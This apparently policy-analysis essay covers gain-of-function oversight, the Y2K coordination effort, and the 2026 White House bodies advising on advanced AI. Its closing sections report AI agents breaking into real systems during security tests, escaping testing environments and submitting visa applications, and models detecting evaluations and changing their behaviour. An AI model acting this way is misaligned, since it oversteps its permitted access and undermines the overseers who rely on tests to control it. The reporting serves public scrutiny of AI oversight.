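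Lipsitch's criticism is harder to dismiss as self-interest, since he had spent more than a decade asking for tighter control. He said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive." The policy's wording supports his view. The government bans an experiment that has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome but may fund one that "could potentially" produce it, if the review body agrees. The policy does not define "substantial risk," so two careful reviewers could disagree about whether the same study is banned.

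It is also unclear how much the benefits count. According to a footnote, officials should weigh a study's possible contribution to medical treatments against the harm. But the review body's stated task is to make sure that a project does not meet the definition of banned research, not to decide whether a dangerous project is worthwhile. Under the 2017 guidance, reviewers had to ask whether the benefits justified the risks. Reviewers could now give the same answer for an experiment with a 1 in 3 million chance of causing a pandemic and one with a 1 in 800 chance, because nobody has to estimate the probability.

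In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infection-control consultant Brenna Doran raised the question of trust, asking what gap the new body would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table." The policy leaves that choice to the funding agencies, whose judgment the new body is meant to check. The requirement to avoid conflicts of interest will also be hard to meet, because the scientists best able to judge these experiments have usually done similar work or accepted money from the agencies that fund it.

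## Appointing one coordinator against a deadline: the year 2000 computer problem

Unlike the gain-of-function pause, which had no end date and lasted more than three years, the year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, had a deadline that no official could extend. Old software might fail when the date changed on January 1, 2000, and experts disagreed about whether the result would be a nuisance or a worldwide recession. In February 1998 Bill Clinton appointed a single coordinator, John Koskinen, to lead the government's response. Very little broke down, and people have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was never that great.

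### Two missing digits

Computer memory was expensive in the 1950s and 1960s, so programmers stored each year as its last two digits, and 1966 became 66. They expected companies to replace the programs long before the century ended. Many companies didn't, and programmers kept using two digits so that new systems would work with old ones.

In 1999, a program that stored years as two digits calculated the age of someone born in 1935 as 99 − 35 = 64. In 2000 it would calculate 00 − 35 = −35. It might then stop, reject the record, or drop the minus sign and treat a retired worker as a 35-year-old.

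Programmers could rewrite the dates with four-digit years. A cheaper method, windowing, had the program read, for example, 00 to 49 as 2000 to 2049 and 50 to 99 as 1950 to 1999. Windowing only postpones the problem, and two systems with different cutoffs can misread each other's dates. Either repair was simple for a single date, but programmers first had to find all the dates. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, published in February 1999 by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, cites an estimate of 36 million programs, written in more than 500 languages.

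Predicting how far the failures would spread was harder still. An unrepaired system could send bad data to a repaired one, as Nunno (1999), in *Year 2000 Problem*, explained to Congress. Even without that, small risks add up. If an organization depends on n systems, and each has a chance q of failing independently, the chance that at least one fails is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If an organization had 50 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one would fail was about 40%. But nobody knew the actual chance of failure for each system, the failures would not be independent, and nobody could say whether one failure would stop an organization or only inconvenience its staff.

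The least understood part of the problem was embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, of which the world had 30 to 50 billion. Koskinen asked chip makers, power companies and telephone companies how many would fail when the date changed, and none of them knew. Engineers worried for about a year that elevators might stop, until testing showed that they would not.

### How the warning reached Clinton

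Programmers had known about the fault for decades. Robert Bemer, who helped create the standard computer code for text, warned about it in print in the 1970s. In 1993 the consultant Peter de Jager alerted a wider audience of computer managers with an article called "Doomsday 2000." Government agencies found the fault when their programs had to process future dates. Social Security's staff, who calculate benefits many years in advance, discovered it in 1989 and began repairs without an order from the White House. Social Security's staff also ran the government's first working committee on the problem, which was set up in 1995.

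The best-documented warning to Clinton himself came from Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had written the alarming 1969 memo about carbon dioxide and was now a senator from New York. In 1996 he asked the Congressional Research Service to study the year 2000 problem, and on July 31 he wrote to Clinton. He later quoted the letter in a Senate statement, which Nuri (1998) reposted to the *IP* mailing list. Moynihan warned of the "extreme negative economic consequences of the Y2K Time Bomb." He asked Clinton to appoint an aide to ensure that every federal agency, and every company doing business with the government, was ready by January 1, 1999, which would leave a year for testing.

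Clinton did not appoint a coordinator for 18 months. Officials said the job already belonged to Sally Katzen, who ran the regulatory office at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), added the problem to its high-risk list in February 1997. That May, only 21% of the major agencies' mission-critical systems were ready for 2000. Route Fifty's *Hill calls for 2000 czar* (1997) reported that the Transportation Department planned to test its systems in December 1999 and start using them in January 2000.

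Four House members asked Clinton for a single coordinator in July 1997, and Senator Robert Bennett asked again in November. Katzen thought the post was unnecessary. In *White House Urged to Name Year 2000 Czar* (Munro and Wakeman, 1998), she said the budget office already had a strategy, the right people and enough money. At the time, her office estimated the federal cost at almost $4 billion, less than half the final figure. Clinton and Vice President Al Gore also had a political reason to avoid taking charge, since whoever did would be blamed for any failures just before the 2000 election.

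On February 4, 1998, shortly after Katzen's move to another White House post became public, Clinton created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. Many computer industry analysts called it "better late than never" (Hayes 1998, *Year 2000 Council Gets Thumbs-Up from Industry*).

The published warnings described the remaining work and the harm if agencies failed to finish it, but gave no probability of disaster. Clinton needed a probability less than Gerald Ford had when facing a possible pandemic in 1976. Programmers could demonstrate the year 2000 problem by setting a computer's clock forward and watching a program fail, while nobody could demonstrate a pandemic to Ford in advance.

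### Why a manager took charge

Koskinen, a lawyer by training, had been the budget office's deputy director for management from 1994 to 1997 and had coordinated the agencies during the 1995 government shutdowns. In the 2020 Government Executive essay *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic*, he called the position "the greatest bag holder job in the world." He expected people to ask what the fuss had been about if things went well, and to ask for his name if they went badly.

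The science adviser's office, OSTP, had only a small part. The order creating the council listed ten bodies that were to help the chairman if he asked, including the National Science and Technology Council, whose work OSTP staff supported (White House, 1998). Neal Lane, the science adviser from 1998, testified to senators about his office's work nine months before the deadline. *Dr. Lane's Senate FY2000 Budget Testimony* (Lane, 1999) discusses a $366 million computing research initiative and mentions food safety and the protection of critical infrastructure, but not the year 2000 problem. Lane was there to defend research budgets, so the omission is weak evidence of a small role, but nothing in the main accounts of the repair effort suggests that OSTP led any of it.

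This made sense for a problem that needed no new science. Koskinen told reporters in July 1998 that the fix was "relatively straightforward" and the difficulty was managing it across millions of lines of code. Unlike OSTP, the budget office could require agencies to report their progress and could help them get money. But it had many other duties, and the problem extended to banks, power companies and foreign governments. So Clinton gave Koskinen the work outside the federal government and left most routine monitoring of agencies with the budget office.

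This division limited the coordinator's power. The budget office, not the council, judged agencies' requests for emergency money. The Senate committee thought the council might have been better suited to judge them, but nobody took up House proposals to give the council more authority.

### Getting competitors to talk

Koskinen described himself in Nextgov's *Council chair to be 'facilitator'* (1998) as a "coordinator, facilitator and catalyst" who would not take over other people's repairs. He visited each cabinet secretary and asked for a representative who could make decisions on the spot. He also invited independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, which usually keep their distance from the White House. All of the regulators he invited agreed to join.

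He attended monthly management meetings at the agencies that were furthest behind, which in July 1998 included the departments of Defense, Energy, Education and Transportation. He mainly pressed them to postpone other computer work. Congress delayed parts of a tax reform law so that the Internal Revenue Service would not have to program them while it was making its year 2000 repairs, and the agency that ran Medicare put off changes required by the 1997 budget law.

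For the rest of the economy, the council set up more than 25 working groups, each led by a federal agency with the relevant trade associations. For example, the Energy Department worked with the electricity industry, and the Federal Reserve worked with the banks. According to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), the groups had more than 250 partner organizations.

Companies were afraid to share what they learned because their lawyers told them that exchanging information with competitors might violate antitrust law, and that customers might sue if a statement about a product turned out to be wrong. Clinton proposed a remedy in July 1998 and signed the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act that October. The act limited companies' liability for statements made in good faith and eased their antitrust concerns. Large telephone companies then offered to help smaller ones,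 and electricity companies held regional meetings to compare test results. A second law, in July 1999, restricted lawsuits over year 2000 failures.

Koskinen also had to frighten managers into making repairs without frightening the public into emptying bank accounts or hoarding food. From January 1999 the council published quarterly reports on each major sector. The oil and gas industry feared that admitting it was only 40% finished would cause alarm. Koskinen answered that people would believe a low figure because nobody would invent one, and that they would then believe the industry when it reported that it had finished. The council ran a telephone line that took about 15,000 calls a month. It also encouraged local meetings, 23 of which Koskinen attended, where residents could question their bank or power company.

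Other countries started later. About 120 sent delegates to a United Nations meeting in December 1998, and Koskinen guessed that half of them weren't sure why they were there. More than 170 countries attended the next meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all had serious repair programs. That month Clinton ordered a command center, the Information Coordination Center, for the date change. Between 175 and 200 people staffed it, collecting reports from agencies, states, industries and foreign governments and rating each sector green, yellow or red.

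### How the stated odds changed

In March 1998 GAO told Congress that at the current pace agencies would not fix all their critical systems in time. The same month the investment economist Edward Yardeni published *Year 2000 Recession?* (1998), a book-length online warning with the motto "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." He later put the chance of a recession at 70%, and was one of the few prominent forecasters to give a number.

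Koskinen would not give odds, saying that "no one has enough hard data to make an estimate at this stage" (Koskinen 1998, *Press Briefing by John Koskinen*). He thought serious problems were avoidable and that the greatest risks were abroad. Health officials had also declined to give odds in 1976, but they had no plan for improving their estimate, whereas the council's quarterly reports would supply the missing data.

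One overall probability would also have been hard to interpret, because it depended on how much repair work people did. Koskinen believed that banks and payroll systems would certainly fail if everyone stopped work, but that there would be only scattered failures if everyone kept going. Someone who expected half the work to get done could honestly give almost any figure in between. The useful information was therefore the share of the work finished, which officials could count.

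In February 1999 Senator Christopher Dodd, the Senate committee's vice chairman, still assumed there would be disruptions and asked only how severe they would be. That month 79% of critical federal systems were ready for 2000, and the share reached 93% later that year. Only 13 of the 24 major agencies met the government's March deadline. In April the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion (1999) announced that key sectors were making progress but still had substantial work to do.

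The estimated failure rate for embedded chips fell furthest. In late 1998 and early 1999 analysts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail, but tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. For 30 billion chips, that cut the expected number of failures from at least 600 million to 300,000. The early estimate was based on very little testing, yet it had encouraged fears about power plants and chemical works.

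By November officials were reassuring the public. Koskinen told a House hearing on November 4 that electricity, telephones, finance and the main transportation systems would work, although "not every system will be fixed," according to the Office of International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). Six days later Clinton said he expected "no major national breakdowns," as CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns* reported. In December, OMB's *11th Quarterly Report* listed 6,167 of 6,175 critical systems as finished.

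Koskinen said in January 2000 that the government had predicted no major failures anywhere. That fairly describes his position in late 1999, but in July 1998 he had said that nobody could know. His change of position was reasonable because the evidence had changed, and the quarterly reports let the public follow it.

### What it cost and what failed

Government Executive's *Agencies are 99.9 percent ready for year 2000* (1999) gave the federal cost as $8.4 billion from 1996 to 2000. The budget office had expected $2.3 billion in February 1997, and an estimate at the first congressional hearing, in April 1996, was $30 billion. Both were off by a factor of about three and a half, the budget office's too low and the hearing's too high.

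Estimates for the whole country and the world were much rougher. The Commerce Department put total American spending at about $100 billion, while one research firm estimated $134 billion and another $150 billion to $225 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $200 billion, Koskinen's figure, to $500 billion. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) gives most of these figures and explains that there was no agreed method of counting.

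Several systems did fail:

- A ground station that processed data from intelligence satellites stopped working, and the Defense Department did not fully restore it until January 3.
- Equipment that warns of dangerous wind shifts near runways failed at eight sites for about two hours. The weather was calm enough that it did not matter.
- Medicare contractors received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099, mostly from doctors and hospitals that had not updated their software.
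- Japanese operators lost some of their ability to monitor safety systems at nuclear power plants.
- On February 29 Louisiana's system for checking Medicaid eligibility rejected the date and was down for about ten hours.

No one will ever know the full list of failures, since companies and governments had no reason to publicize them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international coordination center, although reliable news services had reported incidents in many of those countries. Some errors were also hard to detect. Starting in January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them were wrongly told that their babies had a low risk of Down syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May.

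### Was the money needed?

In October 1997 Moynihan told the Senate, in *The Rallying Cry of The Economist*, that the magazine's editors thought much of the alarm was overstated but still took the problem seriously. After the date passed quietly, skeptics could point to Italy, Spain and Russia, which had spent less per person than the United States and had not suffered noticeably more. The Australian economist John Quiggin made this case at length in 2005, arguing that for many organizations it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever failed.

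Koskinen replied to this argument two weeks after the date change, in an interview published as the Office of International Information Programs' *What Happened to Y2K?* (2000). He said that many countries had few digital systems to fail, because their power and telephone networks ran on older analog equipment. He added that countries that started late could use the findings of those that started early. For example, once American engineers had established that elevators were safe, nobody else needed to check them. In mid-1999, the chemical industry and the Environmental Protection Agency published a short guide showing which plant systems were at risk.

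The Senate committee called the good results abroad "somewhat surprising." It added that outsiders had known little about other countries' technology, that multinational companies had repaired their foreign operations, and that countries had done more in the last two months of 1999 than anyone noticed. Many countries also set their computers' clocks back as a temporary fix or switched to manual controls for the night. Stuart Umpleby, a management professor at George Washington University, pointed out that organizations had shut down a lot of equipment during the changeover, and that some of that equipment was vulnerable only at that moment.

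These explanations are plausible, but they also lend considerable support to the skeptics. If late starters could get by with borrowed fixes and a few weeks' work, some early starters had probably spent too much. Still, not every country could have waited, because someone had to develop the fixes that others borrowed.

American small businesses are a better test than foreign countries because they operated in the same economy as the large companies. Roughly 1.5 million of them reportedly did nothing to prepare. On the first working day of 2000, the Small Business Administration received about 40 calls about computer problems, near its usual number. But small businesses mostly used recent, standard software, whose makers often supplied free corrections, and they could write invoices by hand for a day. They also relied on banks and telephone companies that had repaired their own systems.

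Koskinen agreed that many people had fixed their systems "in an ad hoc way, at the end," and had come through well, but he argued that large organizations could not have done so. Federal agencies started in 1995 and were still working in mid-1999, and the major banks also needed years. Los Angeles County estimated that without repairs about 60% of its computer systems would have stopped, leaving it unable to pay its staff or people on benefits.

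The expected-loss rule gives a rough idea of how serious the danger had to be to justify the $100 billion that Americans spent, which was about 1% of a year's national output. If a recession caused by computer failures would have cost 2% of a year's output (an invented figure), or about $190 billion, the spending was worthwhile only if it reduced the chance of that recession by more than 52 percentage points. Yardeni's 70% forecast would justify it, but a 10% forecast would not. If a quarter of the money bought new equipment that organizations would soon have needed anyway, the threshold falls to about 39 points. A failure of the banks and stock markets, which Koskinen thought certain without repairs, would have cost far more than $190 billion, so it would justify the spending at much lower odds.

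That calculation treats the spending as one decision, but thousands of organizations decided separately. Koskinen thought this was a safeguard, since large companies do not spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a salesman's word. But he also pointed out that no executive whose systems failed in January 2000 could have defended himself by showing how much money he had saved. An executive who spent too much faced no comparable embarrassment, so some overspending was likely even if everyone was honest.

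The official reviews supported the spending. The Senate committee concluded in February 2000 that the effort was justified and the money "indeed necessary." GAO reported that September that critical services could have been disrupted if Congress, the administration, the states or industry had not taken the problem seriously, and it called Koskinen's leadership pivotal. Neither body was a detached judge, since the committee had held 35 hearings urging people to act and GAO had issued more than 160 reports and statements. Neither compared organizations that made repairs with similar ones that did not.

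GAO wanted Congress to consider creating a permanent chief information officer for the whole government, modeled partly on Koskinen's role. The budget office disagreed, arguing that the year 2000 problem had been much simpler than computer security because it was finite, had a fixed deadline and needed no long-term research. GAO accepted that the problem was unique but thought a full-time leader would still be valuable. Koskinen's experience supports the budget office's point about the deadline. In Government Technology's *The Lessons of Y2K*, he said that people find it easier to procrastinate on longer-term problems, and that he expected computer security would not get the same attention until after a major failure.

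### The preparedness paradox

Koskinen thought Y2K was a case of the preparedness paradox. He said "we did it too well," and he worried that people would dismiss the next warning because so little had gone wrong.

Successful prevention removes most of the evidence about whether it was necessary, so a quiet New Year's Day was weak evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. The calculation that lowered the swine flu estimates after a quiet summer shows why. Suppose that before the date someone put the chance of a real danger at 50%. If nobody had made repairs and a real danger would have left only a 10% chance of a quiet day, the estimate falls to about 9% after a quiet day. If good repairs raised that 10% chance to 90%, the estimate falls only to about 47%.

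The paradox also protects people who raise false alarms, because they can claim to have prevented any predicted disaster that doesn't happen. The halted 1976 vaccination campaign could not have prevented one, because the virus had disappeared before the first shot. For the computer problem, tests made before the repairs and systems that repairers missed or ignored provide better evidence of whether the danger was real.

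| Evidence | If the danger was real | If it was a false alarm | What people found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before repair | Many systems fail | Few fail | Los Angeles County expected about 60% of its systems to stop, but almost no embedded chips failed |
| Systems that repairers missed | Errors appear on the date | They run normally | Medicare claims, runway equipment and a satellite ground station all had errors |
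| Countries and firms that did little | More failures than elsewhere | No more than elsewhere | No clear difference, but they depended less on old, complex systems and could borrow fixes |

The test results are the strongest evidence because they did not depend on what anyone did afterward. They point to a real danger in the large programs that handled money, benefits and records, and to a mostly false alarm about the chips inside machinery. The chip estimate was wrong for most of 1999, but engineers could correct it only by testing chips, so part of the money spent on the chip problem went to that testing.

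## Who advises the president on advanced AI now

Barack Obama's science office, OSTP, released the first major White House reports on artificial intelligence (AI) in October 2016. In the main one, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a committee of agency officials agreed with industry experts that machines with general, human-like intelligence were at least decades away. It concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy." In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Joe Biden's science adviser, showed him ChatGPT on a laptop in the Oval Office, Wired later reported. She worked on the government's response with Biden's chief of staff, Jeff Zients, deputy chief of staff Bruce Reed and other White House aides. That July seven companies promised to test new models before release and to share what they learned about the dangers. In October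 Biden signed an executive order that required companies to tell the Commerce Department when they trained the largest models and how those models did in safety tests. Much of the order dealt with other subjects, such as job training and workplace surveillance.

Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later told officials to end the measures that came from it. His AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated AI as a race with China that the country would win by leaving companies alone, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration grew more cautious in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic, a leading AI company, built a model called Mythos that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. In May the New York Times reported that the White House might set up a working group to oversee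 tests of powerful models before release. Hardin (2026) called Mythos "a wakeup call" in *White House working group on AI*, a statement for a group that campaigns for limits on AI.

### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration now calls AI "super intelligence." Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, replacing the older term, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The new term covers all AI, so bodies with the new term in their names do not deal only with machines that might outthink people.

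Trump announced a voluntary safety accord with AI companies the same day. Many of the executives who came to Washington for it had called for a slowdown in development (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord is one page long and has no penalties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now owns his AI company, signed it. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

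In early October Trump named four officials to lead a Super Intelligence Force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it and whom the press calls the AI czar
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices
- Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense in charge of research
- Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and used to help manage a venture capital firm that invests in AI

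All four have law degrees, and none has worked as an AI researcher. Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to the Force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

The Force has no statutory authority or budget, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026, The Next Web). It can recommend and persuade, but any binding step would have to come from Congress or an agency with its own powers. The Force's 120-day term began when it adopted its charter on October 15, so it ends on February 12, 2027.

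At the first meeting the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a group on the accord. Michael is building a system through which companies will warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other trouble. The leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, weak repairs or attempts to avoid responsibility. Bloomberg, citing a White House account, reported that the meeting did not take up any new laws or rules, so none backed the warning. According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

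### Two camps

The people around the Force disagree about whether the government should oversee AI companies. Curi (2026), in the Axios article *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, describes two camps. Bessent and Wiles have worked behind the scenes for some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models. Michael and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's first AI czar, worry that regulation would slow development and reduce competition. Curi does not say who told her which officials are in which camp, and Kupor told her there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else."

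If she is right, Michael, who is wary of regulation, designs the system for reporting incidents, while the Force as a whole answers partly to Wiles, who wants more oversight. Clayton's job is to reconcile them, and Curi expects him to do it much as he coordinates the intelligence agencies.

Kupor gave the administration's main argument against legislation, which is that the worst course would be "to assume a static set of knowledge" and write rules that then had unintended consequences. This is a fair objection to detailed technical standards, since the models change every few months. It is weaker against a law that only required companies to report accidents or hand over test results, because the government needs that information whatever abilities the models turn out to have. Kupor also told Curi that regulation might end up divided among several agencies, though he said it was too early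 to know what the Force would recommend to Trump.

### The science adviser and his council

Michael Kratsios directs OSTP and is Trump's science adviser. He was the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term and later an executive at Scale AI, which supplies AI developers with training data. He is not one of the Force's four leaders, but he attended its December 3 meeting with the accord companies. More important, he helps manage the government's model testers and co-chairs PCAST, the president's council of outside science advisers.

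Trump set up the present council by executive order in January 2025 to advise him and recommend ways to strengthen American science, according to the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). The Force decided on October 15 to commission a report from it on AI risk. As Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported for Semafor, the report is to cover three areas:

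- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- biosecurity and "dual-use" applications, meaning tools that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
- "model control and accountability"

This is the closest thing to a formal request for advice on severe AI risk that the administration has announced. The announcement did not define the third area, which could include people losing control of an AI system, the possibility that worries some researchers most. The council does not appear to have published the report by early December, and it is not publicly known whether Trump has seen a draft.

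Kratsios shares the chair with Sacks, whom Curi places among those skeptical of regulation. The members include Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, according to TweakTown's *Meet the White House's 'Avengers' team*. Huang's and Zuckerberg's companies both signed the accord, so in asking the council how dangerous their products are, the president has asked two of the people he is trying to supervise. The members know the industry extremely well, and the council can consult outsiders. But skeptics would find a reassuring report from this group hard to accept, while an alarming one would be unusually persuasive because it would go against several members' interests.

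Two other expert bodies, which the Force did not choose, could give it an assessment by people who do not run AI companies. Congress created the National AI Advisory Committee in a law passed at the start of 2021, and the committee's draft report for the incoming administration (NAIAC, 2025) described a duty to advise the president on competitiveness, research, jobs and accountability. The National Academies have reviewed AI's effects on biotechnology. *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety* (Kearney, 2026) describes their more recent quick study of cybersecurity, which concluded that AI would raise the near-term risks of cyberattack but could strengthen defenses in the long run if governments and companies invested and worked together.

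### The government's testers

The government's own technical evidence comes mainly from the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that tests the most advanced models for dangerous abilities. The Biden administration founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration has renamed it twice. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

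Companies let the center test their models voluntarily. In June 2026 Trump signed an order allowing companies to give national security agencies early access to their most capable hacking models for up to 30 days. The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Curi's unnamed sources told her that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had put top models through the Commerce Department's reviews by October.

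The White House finished a framework for these tests in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News reported. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell which abilities the testers look for, what result would count as dangerous, or who in the White House would be told. Keeping some test methods secret is reasonable, since a published list of hacking or biological tests could help people who want to do harm and would let companies train their models to pass. Those reasons do not apply to the basic rules, such as who receives the results and how soon.

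The center's director lost the job in April this year, within days of getting it, and the next one resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute has filled in since then. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely models performed, and members of Congress were asking why. OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had urged the government to give the center more money and support.

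In October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarized the report, which cited an unnamed White House official and an unnamed senior Commerce official. The Commerce official said Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help manage the center. In November the Associated Press reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two unnamed former officials who did not want to cause trouble for current staff. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

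The center probably now reports to the White House in some form, since the accounts come from different people and agree on this. The details are less certain because only one official described Lutnick's invitation and the Associated Press did not name the office.

### Influence or access

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings about cyberattacks or biological weapons to please an industry that the administration has mostly left to regulate itself. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" making such policy. Others think the testers will gain standing, and perhaps money, by working closer to Trump. The White House official who spoke to The Information explained the move by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and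 that the center's leaders needed to be closer to the decisions.

The timing does not establish why the center stopped publishing. If the Commerce official is right, Kratsios and Cairncross began helping to run the center around April. It stopped publishing no later than August, and the plan to move staff became public in October. The center may therefore have stopped after the White House took a share of control, which fits the critics' fear. But it is also underfunded and has lost two directors and other staff, so it may have stopped because nobody was there to finish and approve the reports.

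Both readings could be correct. The testers could brief Kratsios every day while Congress and independent researchers learned nothing, which would leave the president better informed and everyone else less able to check what he was told. Kratsios and Cairncross would also stand between the testers and Trump, so an alarming result would reach him only in the form they chose to give it. The center's conduct in 2027 would be better evidence, above all whether it publishes results that embarrass a major company and whether the White House lets it have a permanent director.

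### What the companies report

The rest of the evidence comes from the companies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, from September 2026, describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, Fortune reported. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, for example by running software or using websites.

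These reports contain details that no outside tester could have obtained, and some are quite damaging to the companies that wrote them. But each company decides what counts as an incident, when to disclose it and how to explain it. A long list of incidents may mean that a company's models behave badly or that the company looks harder for bad behavior. The lists also don't include how many tasks went well.

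Michael's reporting system could fix part of this, since every company would get the same questions. But the companies have reason to be careful about what they report, because Ferguson, another leader of the Force, is running an FTC investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that escaped their testing environments. He is also investigating METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and is one of the few outside sources of evidence on that question.

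The accord should eventually add a third kind of evidence, from auditors. The September text set no dates, but on December 3 the Force and the six companies agreed on some. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Date | What each company has agreed to |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
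| December 31, 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

The controls are supposed to "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways," according to the White House statement that Reuters quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a direct response to the year's break-ins.

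The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. An auditor hired on December 31 would have six weeks before the Force's term ends, so the Force will probably write its recommendations without any audit results. The companies also choose and pay their auditors and set their own minimum standards. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

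Kupor and other officials expect much of the enforcement to come through securities law. If a board receives a bad audit and the company then misleads its investors about safety, its executives could be liable, which gives companies an incentive to be truthful. But securities law protects investors, so a company could disclose a serious danger to them and go on creating it.

### What Trump has been told, and what he has said

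No public document shows who has briefed Trump on severe AI risk, or whether anyone has given him odds of a catastrophe. Clayton could brief him, since his office prepares the president's daily intelligence briefing. Kratsios, Wiles and Bessent also have access to him. Press accounts describe these officials' views on regulation, but none describes a briefing on how likely a catastrophe is.

Trump has certainly heard warnings from the industry, because its leaders made them in public. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the leading companies should slow down together because rapid advances now threatened society's existence. Trump rejected calls for greater oversight, according to PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). On September 13 he had said that some regulation was needed, without giving specifics. PBS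 News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" and said he did not want to give up the country's lead over China. He met many of the worried executives about two weeks later, but what they told him is not public.

The president's own remarks have varied. In February 2024, before he returned to office, he told Fox Business that AI was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there," though he was talking mostly about faked videos. At the end of September 2026 he asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing," and he has called the accord "morally binding." He accepts that companies should take precautions but seems more worried about losing to China than about what the models might do. Kupor described the president's instructions in similar terms, saying that innovation must not be held up and that the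 country must stay ahead while it finds a safe path.

The clearest official judgment about a particular danger came from the December 3 meeting. AI companies had recently made discoveries that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. The White House said that the Force and the companies "reiterated the government's assessment" that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." It did not name the people who made the assessment. It also did not rule out a slower or narrower threat, or give a probability for either.

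### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest thing to a standing panel on AI risk is an international effort led by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop modern AI. After a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked him to lead a regular review of the evidence. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on the second, and an advisory panel with members from about 30 countries and several international organizations commented on it. The British government provides the staff.

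The report sorts the dangers of the most capable systems into misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society, and states what researchers know about each and where they disagree. It does not recommend policies. It finds that experts differ widely on loss of control. Some think it implausible, and others think it likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. The report does not combine these opinions into a single estimate. It also describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that do not work, while one that waits for proof may act too late.

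The experts reported that models had become more likely to detect when someone was testing them and to change their behavior in response. A good result from the Commerce Department's testers may therefore be weaker evidence of how a model will act after release than it seems.

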